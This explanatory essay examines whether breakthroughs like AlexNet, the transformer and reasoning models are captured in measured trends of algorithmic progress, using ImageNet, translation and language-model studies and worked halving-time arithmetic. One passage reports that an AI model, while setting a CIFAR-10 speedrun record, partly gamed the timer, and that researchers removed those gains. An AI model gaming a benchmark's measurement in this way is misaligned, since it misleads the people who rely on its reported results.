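# Are Transformers and Other Past Breakthroughs Already Counted in Measured Trends of Algorithmic Progress?

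## How algorithmic progress is measured, and what it means for a breakthrough to be counted

A system's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). Newer AI systems outperform older ones partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they have learned to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic progress is any change that lets a model reach a given performance with less training compute, such as a better network design. Most estimates also count better training data, which is why Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026).

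Algorithmic progress comes in both small and large steps. The LSTM, a recurrent network, was standard in language modeling until soon after 2017, when the transformer architecture was introduced. The transformer replaced it, and nearly all large language models since then have used transformers. In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Researchers who measure algorithmic progress usually summarize it as a steady yearly rate, which forecasters then extrapolate. The dispute is over whether a rate measured over a period that includes the transformer's introduction already accounts for advances like reasoning models, or whether forecasters should add the effect of reasoning models separately.

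Some forecasts estimate how much training compute a human-level system would need, then project when compute, adjusted for better algorithms, will reach that fixed amount. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" report, which Scott Alexander revisits in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Leaving out a real jump in algorithmic efficiency makes the forecast date too late, and counting the same jump twice makes it too early.

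### The basic quantities

A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

In this first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in 20 every time, its loss is ln 20, or about 3.0. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, gives the same information in a form that is easier to interpret. Here it is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

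A scaling law is a formula that links loss to the resources spent. The version that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, build on is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become, and the other letters constants that researchers fit to data. A simpler law shows the use of such a formula. Suppose loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by about 0.89, which takes it from 3.0 to 2.7 and perplexity from 20 to about 14. Now suppose a new training method achieves that same drop with no extra compute at all. Under the old method the drop would have cost ten times as much, so the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. A method that halves the compute needed for a given loss has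 a gain of 2.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. A developer with ten times the compute of 2020 and algorithms three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute of 2020. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe it concretely as the compute that old models would need to match new ones if developers only made them bigger, gave them more data and did some tuning.

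The halving time is how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. A yearly doubling gives 12 months and a yearly quadrupling gives six. The widely cited figure for language models, about eight months, corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 a year.

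### Two ways to measure a trend

Hernandez and Brown used what can be called the threshold method. A researcher picks a score that some landmark system reached, trains later systems, and notes how much compute each had used when it first matched that score. The researcher then plots each new record low on a logarithmic scale and fits a line through these records. The slope of the line gives the halving time.

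The method requires few assumptions, but it needs models that match an old score and have known training compute, and there are always few of these. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried it as a cross-check but chose not to rely on it, partly because of this shortage and partly because the estimated rate depends on which score is chosen. Sparse data can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho notes that this pair, taken literally, implies progress of 5¹²-fold a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

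Another limit matters more for breakthroughs. Measurement starts only once some system has reached the score, so whatever first made the score reachable came before the chart begins.

The regression method uses all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replace N and D in the scaling law with effective versions that grow exponentially with publication date, so a later model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text. They then fit the formula to the models' losses, sizes, data and dates. The fit gives one doubling time for effective parameters and another for effective data, and the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters double every 30 months and effective data every 20, effective compute doubles every 12, because 1/30 + 1/20 = 1/12.

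Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a quicker method related to the regression. They convert the growth in a capability measure into the growth in compute that would have produced it, then remove the growth in compute that actually occurred. If a year's improvement would have required 12 times the compute, and developers used four times as much, they would attribute the remaining factor of 3 to algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labor or capital. Such a residual includes everything the compute figures don't explain: large and small ideas, better data, and any errors in the compute figures themselves.

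The standard regression assumes that algorithms improve exponentially at a constant rate. The fitted curve would be smooth even if progress had come in jumps, so its smoothness is not evidence that progress was smooth. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues write that their model cannot give reliable information about short periods or single innovations, and that experiments are better for studying those.

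### A breakthrough inside an average

Suppose that small improvements double efficiency every year for nine years, which multiplies it by 2⁹, or 512. Suppose also that a breakthrough in one of those years multiplies efficiency by another 10. A breakthrough of that size is plausible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that gains of about 1.2x are frequent, gains of about 2x are occasional and gains of about 10x are rare.

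The compute requirement fell by a factor of 5,120 in total, which is about 12.3 halvings in 108 months. A smooth trend from the first year to the last therefore has a halving time of about 8.8 months. No single year matched that rate, because the requirement halved every 12 months in the eight years without the breakthrough and fell twentyfold in the remaining year.

(An ordinary least-squares line complicates this slightly, since it gives most weight to a jump in the middle of the period. With evenly spaced data, a breakthrough halfway through would bring the fitted halving time down to about 7.7 months. The same breakthrough a year from either end would leave it at nearly ten.)

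The table compares the progress projected from the 8.8-month average for the years after the measured period with the progress that would occur with and without another tenfold breakthrough in those years.

| Years ahead | Gain from extending the average | Gain with no new breakthrough | Gain with one new breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 80 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 512 | 5,120 |

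If one breakthrough arrives in every nine years, the average is exactly right over nine years, but it is a little too high for each year without a breakthrough and far too low for the year of the breakthrough. A milder version of this happened in practice. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 38 tests into one capability scale and found that a straight line through the leading models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They think reasoning models are the likely cause, and say they chose that date because it was the least favorable one for the forecast.

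The proviso about long forecasts matters a lot, because one breakthrough in nine years is almost no evidence of how often breakthroughs happen. If they arrive at random, the usual 95 percent interval for their rate runs from about one every 20 months to about one every 350 years.

### Three senses of "counted"

Saying that the transformer is "already counted" in a trend may mean only that the measured period includes 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. This is easy to check but proves little. Not every breakthrough passes this check. The best-known trend in image recognition, a 44-fold fall in the compute needed between 2012 and 2019, starts from AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom, so it excludes whatever compute AlexNet itself saved.

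A stronger claim is that the breakthrough made the measured rate of progress faster than it would otherwise have been. Its date alone doesn't establish this, because the breakthrough must also have affected the quantity being measured. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measure how well models predict text after pre-training, and they deliberately leave out post-training, the later stages that adapt a model to particular tasks. An innovation in post-training could therefore greatly change what a model can do without affecting their trend.

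In the nine-year example, the slope includes the tenfold gain, but only as an extra 29 percent or so a year, and nobody could recover the factor of 10 from the slope alone. The breakthrough is therefore not counted in the strongest sense, which would require the trend to show its true size. To measure that size, a researcher must give the breakthrough its own term in the regression or train old and new models side by side.

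The size of a breakthrough may depend on the scale at which it is measured and the algorithm it is compared with. In Amodei's illustration of a twofold gain, a company pays $5 million instead of $10 million for one score on a coding task, and $50 million instead of $100 million for a higher score, so the factor is the same at both budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that real gains often grow with the amount of compute and vary with the older algorithm used as the reference.

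### Changes in level and changes in slope

The tenfold breakthrough in the example is a change in level. Efficiency jumps once, then continues to double every year as before. A breakthrough could instead bring no jump but cut the time efficiency takes to double from 12 months to six, perhaps by opening up a new line of research. After one year, the faster rate has added only a factor of 2, compared with 10 from the jump. The two gains are equal after about three years and four months, and after nine years the faster rate has added a factor of 512.

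Analysts can look for either pattern by fitting separate lines to the data before and after a suspected break, or to the old and new kinds of model, and checking whether these predict later results better than a single line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes this approach, fitting one pair of lines that allows both a jump and a change in slope. Shortly after a breakthrough, though, few data points follow it, so a jump is hard to distinguish from the start of a steeper trend.

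Gains that depend on scale blur the distinction further. Byrnes imagines that the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switch in 2018 and then only build bigger transformers, without inventing anything new, measured efficiency still rises tenfold in seven years, or a little under 40 percent a year. The single switch shows up as a steady trend that lasts only while compute keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme version in which the available compute limits how much better algorithms can help, so without more compute, capabilities eventually stall however good the algorithms become.

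### The argument from precedent and the case against it

With these distinctions in place, the argument that reasoning models need no separate allowance looks like this:

1. The period over which researchers measured algorithmic progress included breakthroughs such as the transformer.
2. Those breakthroughs made the measured trend steeper, so its slope already contains an average contribution from breakthroughs.
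3. Reasoning models are a breakthrough of similar size to the earlier ones, and such breakthroughs keep arriving about as often as before.
4. Reasoning models show up on the same measure as the earlier breakthroughs, as a fall in the training compute needed for a given performance.

A forecaster who extends the trend has therefore already accounted for reasoning models, and adding them separately would count them twice.

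This argument has considerable merit. Every breakthrough looks unprecedented when it arrives, and a forecaster who treats each one as an exception to the trend will keep overestimating progress. But past data can establish only what the old trend contains. The argument also needs claims about the new breakthrough's size, how often breakthroughs like it occur, and how its gains are measured, and past data can't establish those.

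The frequency of breakthroughs is the hardest to measure, because it depends on who draws up the list. Alexander's list in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* has modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024, with gaps of seven, five and two years. The shrinking gaps could mean that breakthroughs are coming faster, or only that recent events tend to look important.

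Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit of reasoning models as a compute-equivalent gain, so the conversion is at least possible. But a reasoning model also uses more inference compute, the computing power used when it answers. Part of its advantage comes from shifting compute from training to use, which a chart of training compute records as a pure reduction. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) classifies reasoning models as algorithmic progress but treats them as a sign that the rate has recently gone up, so classifying them this way doesn't settle whether the old rate covers them.

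The opposing argument is that an average rate of progress can differ from the rate in any particular year. If progress consists of slow stretches and rare jumps, a forecaster who knows that a jump has just happened has information the average does not contain, and should start the forecast from the new, higher level. If the breakthrough also raised the rate of progress, forecasts based on the old trend will fall further behind every year. And if the old measure did not capture this kind of innovation, as a trend in pre-training does not capture post-training, then its past rate cannot have included anything comparable.

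People have raised versions of this worry since the forecasts were first made. Cotra treated steady, incremental progress separately from the chance that a breakthrough would make an impossible training run feasible. Her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a paradigm shift that no efficiency figure could express. Alexander concluded in 2026 that no such shift had happened. He does see a "kink" in 2024, when reasoning arrived, but in a quantity that Cotra was not measuring, and probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

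The opposing argument can lead to double counting. If, in the nine-year example, a new tenfold breakthrough arrives in the first year after the measured period, the true gain after three years is 80-fold, while the old trend predicts 17-fold. The critics are then right that the trend is too low, by a factor of nearly five. But a forecaster who adds a tenfold allowance and keeps the 8.8-month halving time will predict a 51,200-fold gain after nine years, when the true gain, with breakthroughs at their old frequency, is 5,120-fold. The forecast is ten times too high because the 8.8-month halving time already includes an average share of breakthroughs. A forecaster who counts the new breakthrough separately has to use the 12-month halving time for the years that follow it.

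## Image recognition from 2012 to 2019: a trend that begins after its largest breakthrough

Researchers first measured a long trend of algorithmic progress in deep learning in image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labeled images. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed every year to classify images from a subset of it that has 1,000 categories. Programs are usually scored by top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among their five best guesses. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4 percent of the images wrong by this measure. The runner-up got 26.2 percent wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A year later, the vast majority of entrants used the same kind of network.

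### Forty-four times less compute

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet as the baseline for their threshold method. They retrained it from public code and used the top-5 accuracy it reached, 79.1 percent, as the threshold for later networks. They trained most of those networks with the settings that came with the code. To calculate training compute, they multiplied the number of operations per image by the number of images in an epoch (one full pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs. For EfficientNet, the newest network, they got the training details from its developers.

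The line fitted to the 44-fold fall has a halving time of 16 months. The table lists the networks that held the record, and its last column shows what a steady 16-month halving from 2012 would have given by the same calendar year.

| Record-holder | Year | Epochs needed | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Gain on a 16-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | – | 1 |
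| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 11 | 2.6 | 13 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 21 | 1.9 | 13 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 25 | 1.2 | 23 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 44 | 1.8 | 38 |

The improvements were uneven. GoogLeNet cut the requirement more than fourfold in two years, and then none of the tested networks beat it until 2017, when two did. The second ShuffleNet improved on the first by only about a fifth. Yet no record is off the trend line by more than a factor of about 1.6, and a gap that small is easy to overlook on a logarithmic chart that covers a factor of 44. Any series of record lows will also slope downward, because each new record must be lower than the last. These six points fit steady progress and progress in jumps about equally well.

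Every network in the table is convolutional, meaning that it scans the image with small learned filters. There is no transformer among them, so nobody can say that the 16-month figure already includes the transformer. (The transformer does appear in Hernandez and Brown's separate comparison of translation systems, where it matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.)

ResNet's absence from the table is odder. It won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57 percent and was the first winner to beat a trained human's error of roughly 5 percent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). It made very deep networks trainable mainly by using residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. But ResNet-50, a widely used version, needed nearly twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's modest accuracy. When Hernandez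 and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit this easier target, it needed 2.1 times less compute than the full-size version, which would have put it about 9 percent ahead of GoogLeNet. One of the field's most influential designs would therefore have barely shown up on this chart. It affected the trend later and indirectly, because ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use residual connections.

Experimenters' choices also changed the measured gain about as much as some of the records did. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. On the other hand, they did little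 tuning of the later networks and started their copy of AlexNet from better initial values than the original, which probably made the gain look too small.

As a check, they repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9 percent. The compute needed to reach that accuracy fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. They were surprised that this rate was so close to the first, since they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the threshold.

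### Which ideas produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to five things:

- batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training
- residual connections
- sparsity, which means leaving out many of the possible connections
- choosing a network size that suits the target
- architecture search, in which a program looks for good designs

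They acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak. They ran some ablations, which are experiments that remove one feature at a time, but relied mostly on what each method's inventors credited for the improvement, and they note that inventors have an incentive to stress novelty. The 14-fold saving for batch normalization comes from its inventors and refers to a different accuracy target. The 4.3-fold figure for sparsity is GoogLeNet's entire gain over AlexNet. They credit architecture search with EfficientNet's 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet. They also tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, but it did not learn at all, so they could not calculate a factor from it.

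The factors cannot all be independent, because multiplying 14, 4.3, 1.8 and the 2.1 from resizing ResNet gives almost 230, about five times the total gain, even without counting residual connections. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, studied such interactions on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. Most features saved about the same number of epochs in a slow training method as in a fast one. For example, adding one way of setting the initial weights cut the slow method from 21 epochs to 18, and removing it from the fast method raised the requirement from 9.9 epochs to 12.8. Both savings are about three epochs, but the first is a factor of 1.17 and the second a factor of 1.29. The same innovation can therefore have different compute-equivalent gains, depending on the methods it is combined with.

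Gains from better network designs are also hard to separate from gains from better training methods. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) notes that published accuracies for the same ResNet-50 range from 75.2 to 79.5 percent. If researchers compare a new network trained with the latest methods to an old one with its original training, they credit the new design with both gains.

### AlexNet's own gain

The 44-fold figure leaves out AlexNet's gain because no earlier method had reached the threshold of 79.1 percent accuracy. That threshold allows an error rate of 20.9 percent, and the winners of 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent. A researcher could only guess how much bigger those older systems would have had to be to reach it, assuming that size would have helped them at all.

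A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher chooses the 2011 winner's accuracy of 74.2 percent, that system becomes the first point on the chart, and the trend leaves out any compute it saved over earlier systems instead. AlexNet would now count, but only as a way to reach 74.2 percent, not for the higher accuracy that made it important.

Hernandez and Brown believe AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed to reach its level of performance, but they did not try to estimate by how much. To suggest the possible scale, they imagine simply enlarging DQN, an early game-playing network, until it plays Go as well as AlphaGo, the system that later beat top professionals. They think this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. If the comparison goes back further, to brute-force search, the saving is so large that the number means little. They conclude that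 efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterward, and that 44-fold may be a strong underestimate of progress in image classification. A summary that OpenAI, their employer, published with the paper says such breakthroughs may have reduced the resources needed from "totally infeasible" to "merely high".

Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain or more. This figure is based on the reasoning above, not measurement, and it refers to new capabilities in general, including AlexNet, early neural translation and AlphaGo.

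The only direct measurement of AlexNet's jump uses error rates. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet was three years ahead of the earlier trend in the raw error rate, four years ahead on a logarithmic scale, and six years ahead if progress is measured as one divided by the error rate. The jump is big but short of the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for. The earlier trend also consists of only two contests. We can't convert the jump into compute without knowing how much the older methods would have gained from more compute.

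Including the missing factor would shorten the halving time considerably. If AlexNet were 100 times as efficient as the best method of 2010, the gain from 2010 to 2019 would be 4,400-fold, and the halving time would be about nine months instead of 16. A factor of 10 would shorten it to about 12 months.

Estimates built on the trend also omit AlexNet's gain. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because it leaves out new capabilities. Cotra started from the same trend in her "Biological Anchors" report but halved its speed, because researchers get much quicker feedback on ImageNet than they would on the way to a human-level system. Her reasoning implies that the trend is too fast,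 while omitting AlexNet would make it too slow, and nobody has measured either effect.

This is a poor precedent for the claim that breakthroughs are already in the trend. Anyone who extends the 16-month line projects the kind of improvements that followed AlexNet and makes no allowance for another breakthrough like AlexNet. The line may cover reasoning models if they are more like ShuffleNet, which reached already attainable scores with less compute, but it includes no comparable advance if they reach scores that earlier models could not have reached at any practical size.

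### A second estimate, with a constant rate built in

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the regression method instead. They collected published ImageNet results for over a hundred networks and left out re-implementations, which they considered unreliable. They also left out networks designed by architecture search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet, the last record-holder in the table above. Their formula is

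accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × ln(compute)

D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × ln(images)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Accuracy is close to 100 percent only if effective compute (C) and effective data (D) are both large. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a network's first guess is right.

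The rate of progress comes from two fitted numbers. Each year adds 0.159 to C, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.154. A year of algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, which implies a halving time of about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled versions of the data and found an average halving time of nine months.

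The 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from four to 25 months. Over seven years, a halving time of 25 months gives a tenfold gain, while one of four months gives a two-million-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and 44-fold gain fall well inside this range, so the two papers are consistent, but the newer one barely narrows the estimate. The newer paper also uses AlexNet as its baseline, so it too leaves out AlexNet's own gain.

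Erdil and Besiroglu think Hernandez and Brown got a slower rate partly because AlexNet's accuracy is such an easy target. They show how the halving time depends on the threshold:

| Threshold (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

Developers can reach a low threshold with an old method by adding compute, so new methods save only a moderate amount of it. But the old method levels off before it reaches a high threshold, so the compute it would need becomes enormous. A halving time of 0.67 months implies about 250,000-fold progress a year, which is not a realistic rate of research progress. As with AlexNet, almost all of the progress at the edge of what any system can do looks algorithmic.

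Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as variation by about a factor of ten, but almost all of it comes from the last row. Between 60 and 84 percent, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4, which fits Hernandez and Brown's halving times of 16 and 17 months at two quite different accuracies. The threshold therefore can't fully explain the gap between the papers. At AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63 percent, the table implies a halving time of between seven and eight months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that an old network retrained years later benefits from better software and so looks more efficient than it was.

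Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values to divide the credit for rising accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. The calculation starts with an early network and changes its year, compute and data to those of a later network, one at a time. Each change gets credit for the rise in predicted accuracy it produces, averaged over all possible orders. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms get 65 percent of the credit and compute 35 percent. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a transformer for images, algorithms and compute get about 44 percent each and data 12 percent. Across all such pairs, the share for algorithms ranges from 25 to 71 percent. Their summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), gives rough overall shares of 45 percent each for algorithms and compute and 10 percent for data.

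In the ViT-H/14 calculation, "algorithms" means only the change of year. The formula has no term for a network's design, so a convolutional network with the same date, compute and data would get the same share for algorithms. BiT-L, a large convolutional network that came out about a year before ViT-H/14, gets 41 percent in the comparison with AlexNet. The transformer is inside the measured period and its results help set the slope, but the calculation does not isolate the size of its contribution.

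### Smoothness as an assumption

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula uses one rate of progress for the whole period. They explain in an appendix that this was a compromise. They would have preferred to give each year its own level of efficiency, which could have revealed jumps and slow periods, but they had too few networks, mostly from the later years, and the yearly estimates would have been too noisy to use. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace of innovation was constant, because they could not test this reliably with their data.

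In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the researchers calls the dataset poor in unusual cases and ImageNet "just a bad benchmark", and would not trust the formula outside the range of the data. The researchers used ImageNet because older networks have no results on the better benchmarks.

As with the language-model regression, the nine-month figure is not evidence of smooth progress. Hernandez and Brown did not assume a steady rate when they measured their records, and the records came in unequal steps. Anyone who argues that ResNet or the vision transformer fit a smooth trend, or that they caused a jump, needs other evidence.

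### Vision after 2019

The ImageNet classification contest ended in 2017, when the winner got only 2.25 percent of images wrong, which left little improvement to measure. OpenAI promised to keep a public record of later efficiency gains at AlexNet's level of performance and opened a repository for it, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, but no newer halving time for ImageNet seems to have replaced the two old estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still quotes the 44-fold gain and the 16-month halving time, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still cites Erdil and Besiroglu among the estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

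Later work has mostly compared particular methods, and it leaves the transformer's gain in vision in doubt. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that it matched the performance of ResNets with two to four times less compute, averaged over five datasets. But *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) trained a newer family of convolutional networks on about four billion images and found that these networks matched the reported results of vision transformers at comparable compute. The transformer may have had a real advantage over the ResNets of 2020 that better convolutional networks later erased. Either way, its gain in vision was no larger than GoogLeNet's in 2014.

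On CIFAR-10, Jordan reached 94 percent accuracy in 2024 with 26 times less compute than the best method of 2011 had used to reach 80.5 percent. Since the older method never reached 94 percent, the gain at that level is larger, but its size is again unknown. This comparison starts a year before AlexNet, but it doesn't capture how much compute neural networks saved over older techniques, because the 2011 method was also a neural network.

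The measured gain depends on the accuracy threshold here too. Later versions in Jordan's code repository, *cifar10-airbench*, cut the compute needed to reach 94 percent accuracy from 0.36 to 0.29 quadrillion operations, a gain of about 1.2-fold. For 96 percent, they cut it from 7.2 to 3.1 quadrillion, a gain of 2.3-fold.

An AI model set the latest record for training to 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum Research gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the fastest known program, and the model cut the training time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, after the researchers removed gains that came from gaming the timer. Most of the remaining gain came from training on shrunken images first, which had been standard in fast ImageNet training for years but which nobody had used in the public CIFAR-10 records. Because the record is measured in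 seconds, it also reflects how well the program uses the chip, so it can't simply extend a trend measured in operations.

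## The transformer in the language-model trend, 2012 to 2023

The transformer began as a translation system, and the earliest estimates of how much compute it saved come from translation. Hernandez and Brown compared the 2017 transformer with two older systems on a standard English-to-French test. Seq2Seq, from 2014, used LSTMs to read a sentence and then write its translation. GNMT, introduced by Google in 2016, was a larger and more elaborate LSTM system.

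Hernandez and Brown took the older systems' total training compute from existing estimates, and the transformer's developers told them at what point in its training the transformer had matched each older system. They did not retrain any of the systems themselves.

| Older system | Its training compute (FLOP) | Full transformer run (FLOP) | Share of the run needed to catch up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
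| Seq2Seq | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 20% | 61 |
| GNMT | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 68% | 9 |

The transformer came in two sizes, and the comparison with GNMT uses the larger one. A 61-fold gain in three years corresponds to a halving time of six months, and a ninefold gain in one year to about four months. At the 16-month halving time from ImageNet, the gain over three years would have been less than fivefold.

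Each of these trends has only two points, and the transformer is the second in both. Both trends certainly count it, but they also count everything else translation researchers learned between the two points. One such advance was attention, which lets a network look back at any word of the input. GNMT already used attention, and the transformer's developers built their whole design around it. The factor of 9 is therefore a better guide to the transformer's own contribution than the factor of 61.

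Both factors are probably somewhat too high, because they count the older system's whole training run, including the long final stretch in which scores barely rise, but count the transformer's run only until it matched the older system's score. AlexNet's last 28 epochs inflated the ImageNet gain in the same way. The longer translation trend also leaves out whatever compute Seq2Seq saved over earlier methods, just as the ImageNet trend leaves out AlexNet's own gain.

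### How 231 models give a halving time of eight months

The main evidence on language models is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2024 and published in revised form at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, including 25 they tested themselves. About 231 of these had the perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size required for the regression. The scores come from three standard text collections, Penn Treebank and two made from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2). Ho and colleagues used at most three models from any one paper to keep a few papers from dominating the result.

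Their preferred formula is the scaling law with a date term attached to each part:

L = A/N^α × e^(−a·t) + B/D^β × e^(−b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The exponents α and β describe how quickly loss falls as developers add parameters and data, while a and b describe how quickly it falls over time. A and B can differ between the three text collections, but everything else is the same for all three. The formula leaves out E, the loss that no model can avoid, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

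The halving time follows from comparing the two kinds of improvement. Doubling the training data multiplies the second part of the formula by 2^(−β). Waiting t years multiplies it by e^(−b·t). The two are equal when

t = β × ln 2 / b

In the revised paper, β is 0.030 and b is 0.038, so progress over time has the same effect as doubling the data every 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The same calculation for parameters gives almost no progress, because a is close to zero. Adding the two growth rates gives a compute halving time of about 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and got a median of 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

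The fit makes nearly all progress look like better use of data. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho later called this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to better use of parameters instead. The estimate of total progress was much more stable than its division between data and parameters.

Ho and colleagues obtained their headline halving time of about eight months by pooling estimates from about 90 combinations of formula and fitting settings. The pooled estimates have a median of 7.5 months.

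The preprint has a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, and the revised paper has a wider 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues had rechecked their data and corrected errors, but they also calculated the headline interval differently. The preprint's interval came from the preferred formula alone, while the revised one comes from the pooled results and so includes the disagreement between formulas. They also changed the pooling to cover more distinct formulas.

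The revised interval of 2 to 22 months is the better one to use, because nobody knows which formula is right, but it is far less informative. It corresponds to between about 1.5-fold and 64-fold progress a year, while the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The trend isn't precise enough to reveal a breakthrough's effect on it, but anyone who quotes the preprint's interval will think it is.

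### A separate term for the transformer

The standard fit, like the formula for vision, has no term for a model's architecture. To measure the transformer's own effect, Ho and colleagues added a term that multiplies every transformer's loss by the same constant, between 0 and 1. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

In the revised paper, the constant lowers a transformer's loss by 5.4 percent. Ho and colleagues calculated that a non-transformer would need 9.6 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The multiple is so large for a small drop in loss because loss in the fitted formula falls very slowly as compute grows.

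The more familiar figure comes from the preprint, where Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at a factor of 7.2, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The revised paper changed the estimate, but its conclusion still gives the old range of "between 3x and 46x".

To express the gain as a share of all algorithmic progress, they compared it with the total gain from 2014 to 2023, which they put at about 22,000-fold and rounded to 20,000. Efficiency gains multiply, so the comparison uses logarithms:

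log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 0.20

The transformer therefore accounts for about 20 percent of the progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. With the revised gain of 9.6, its share is 23 percent.

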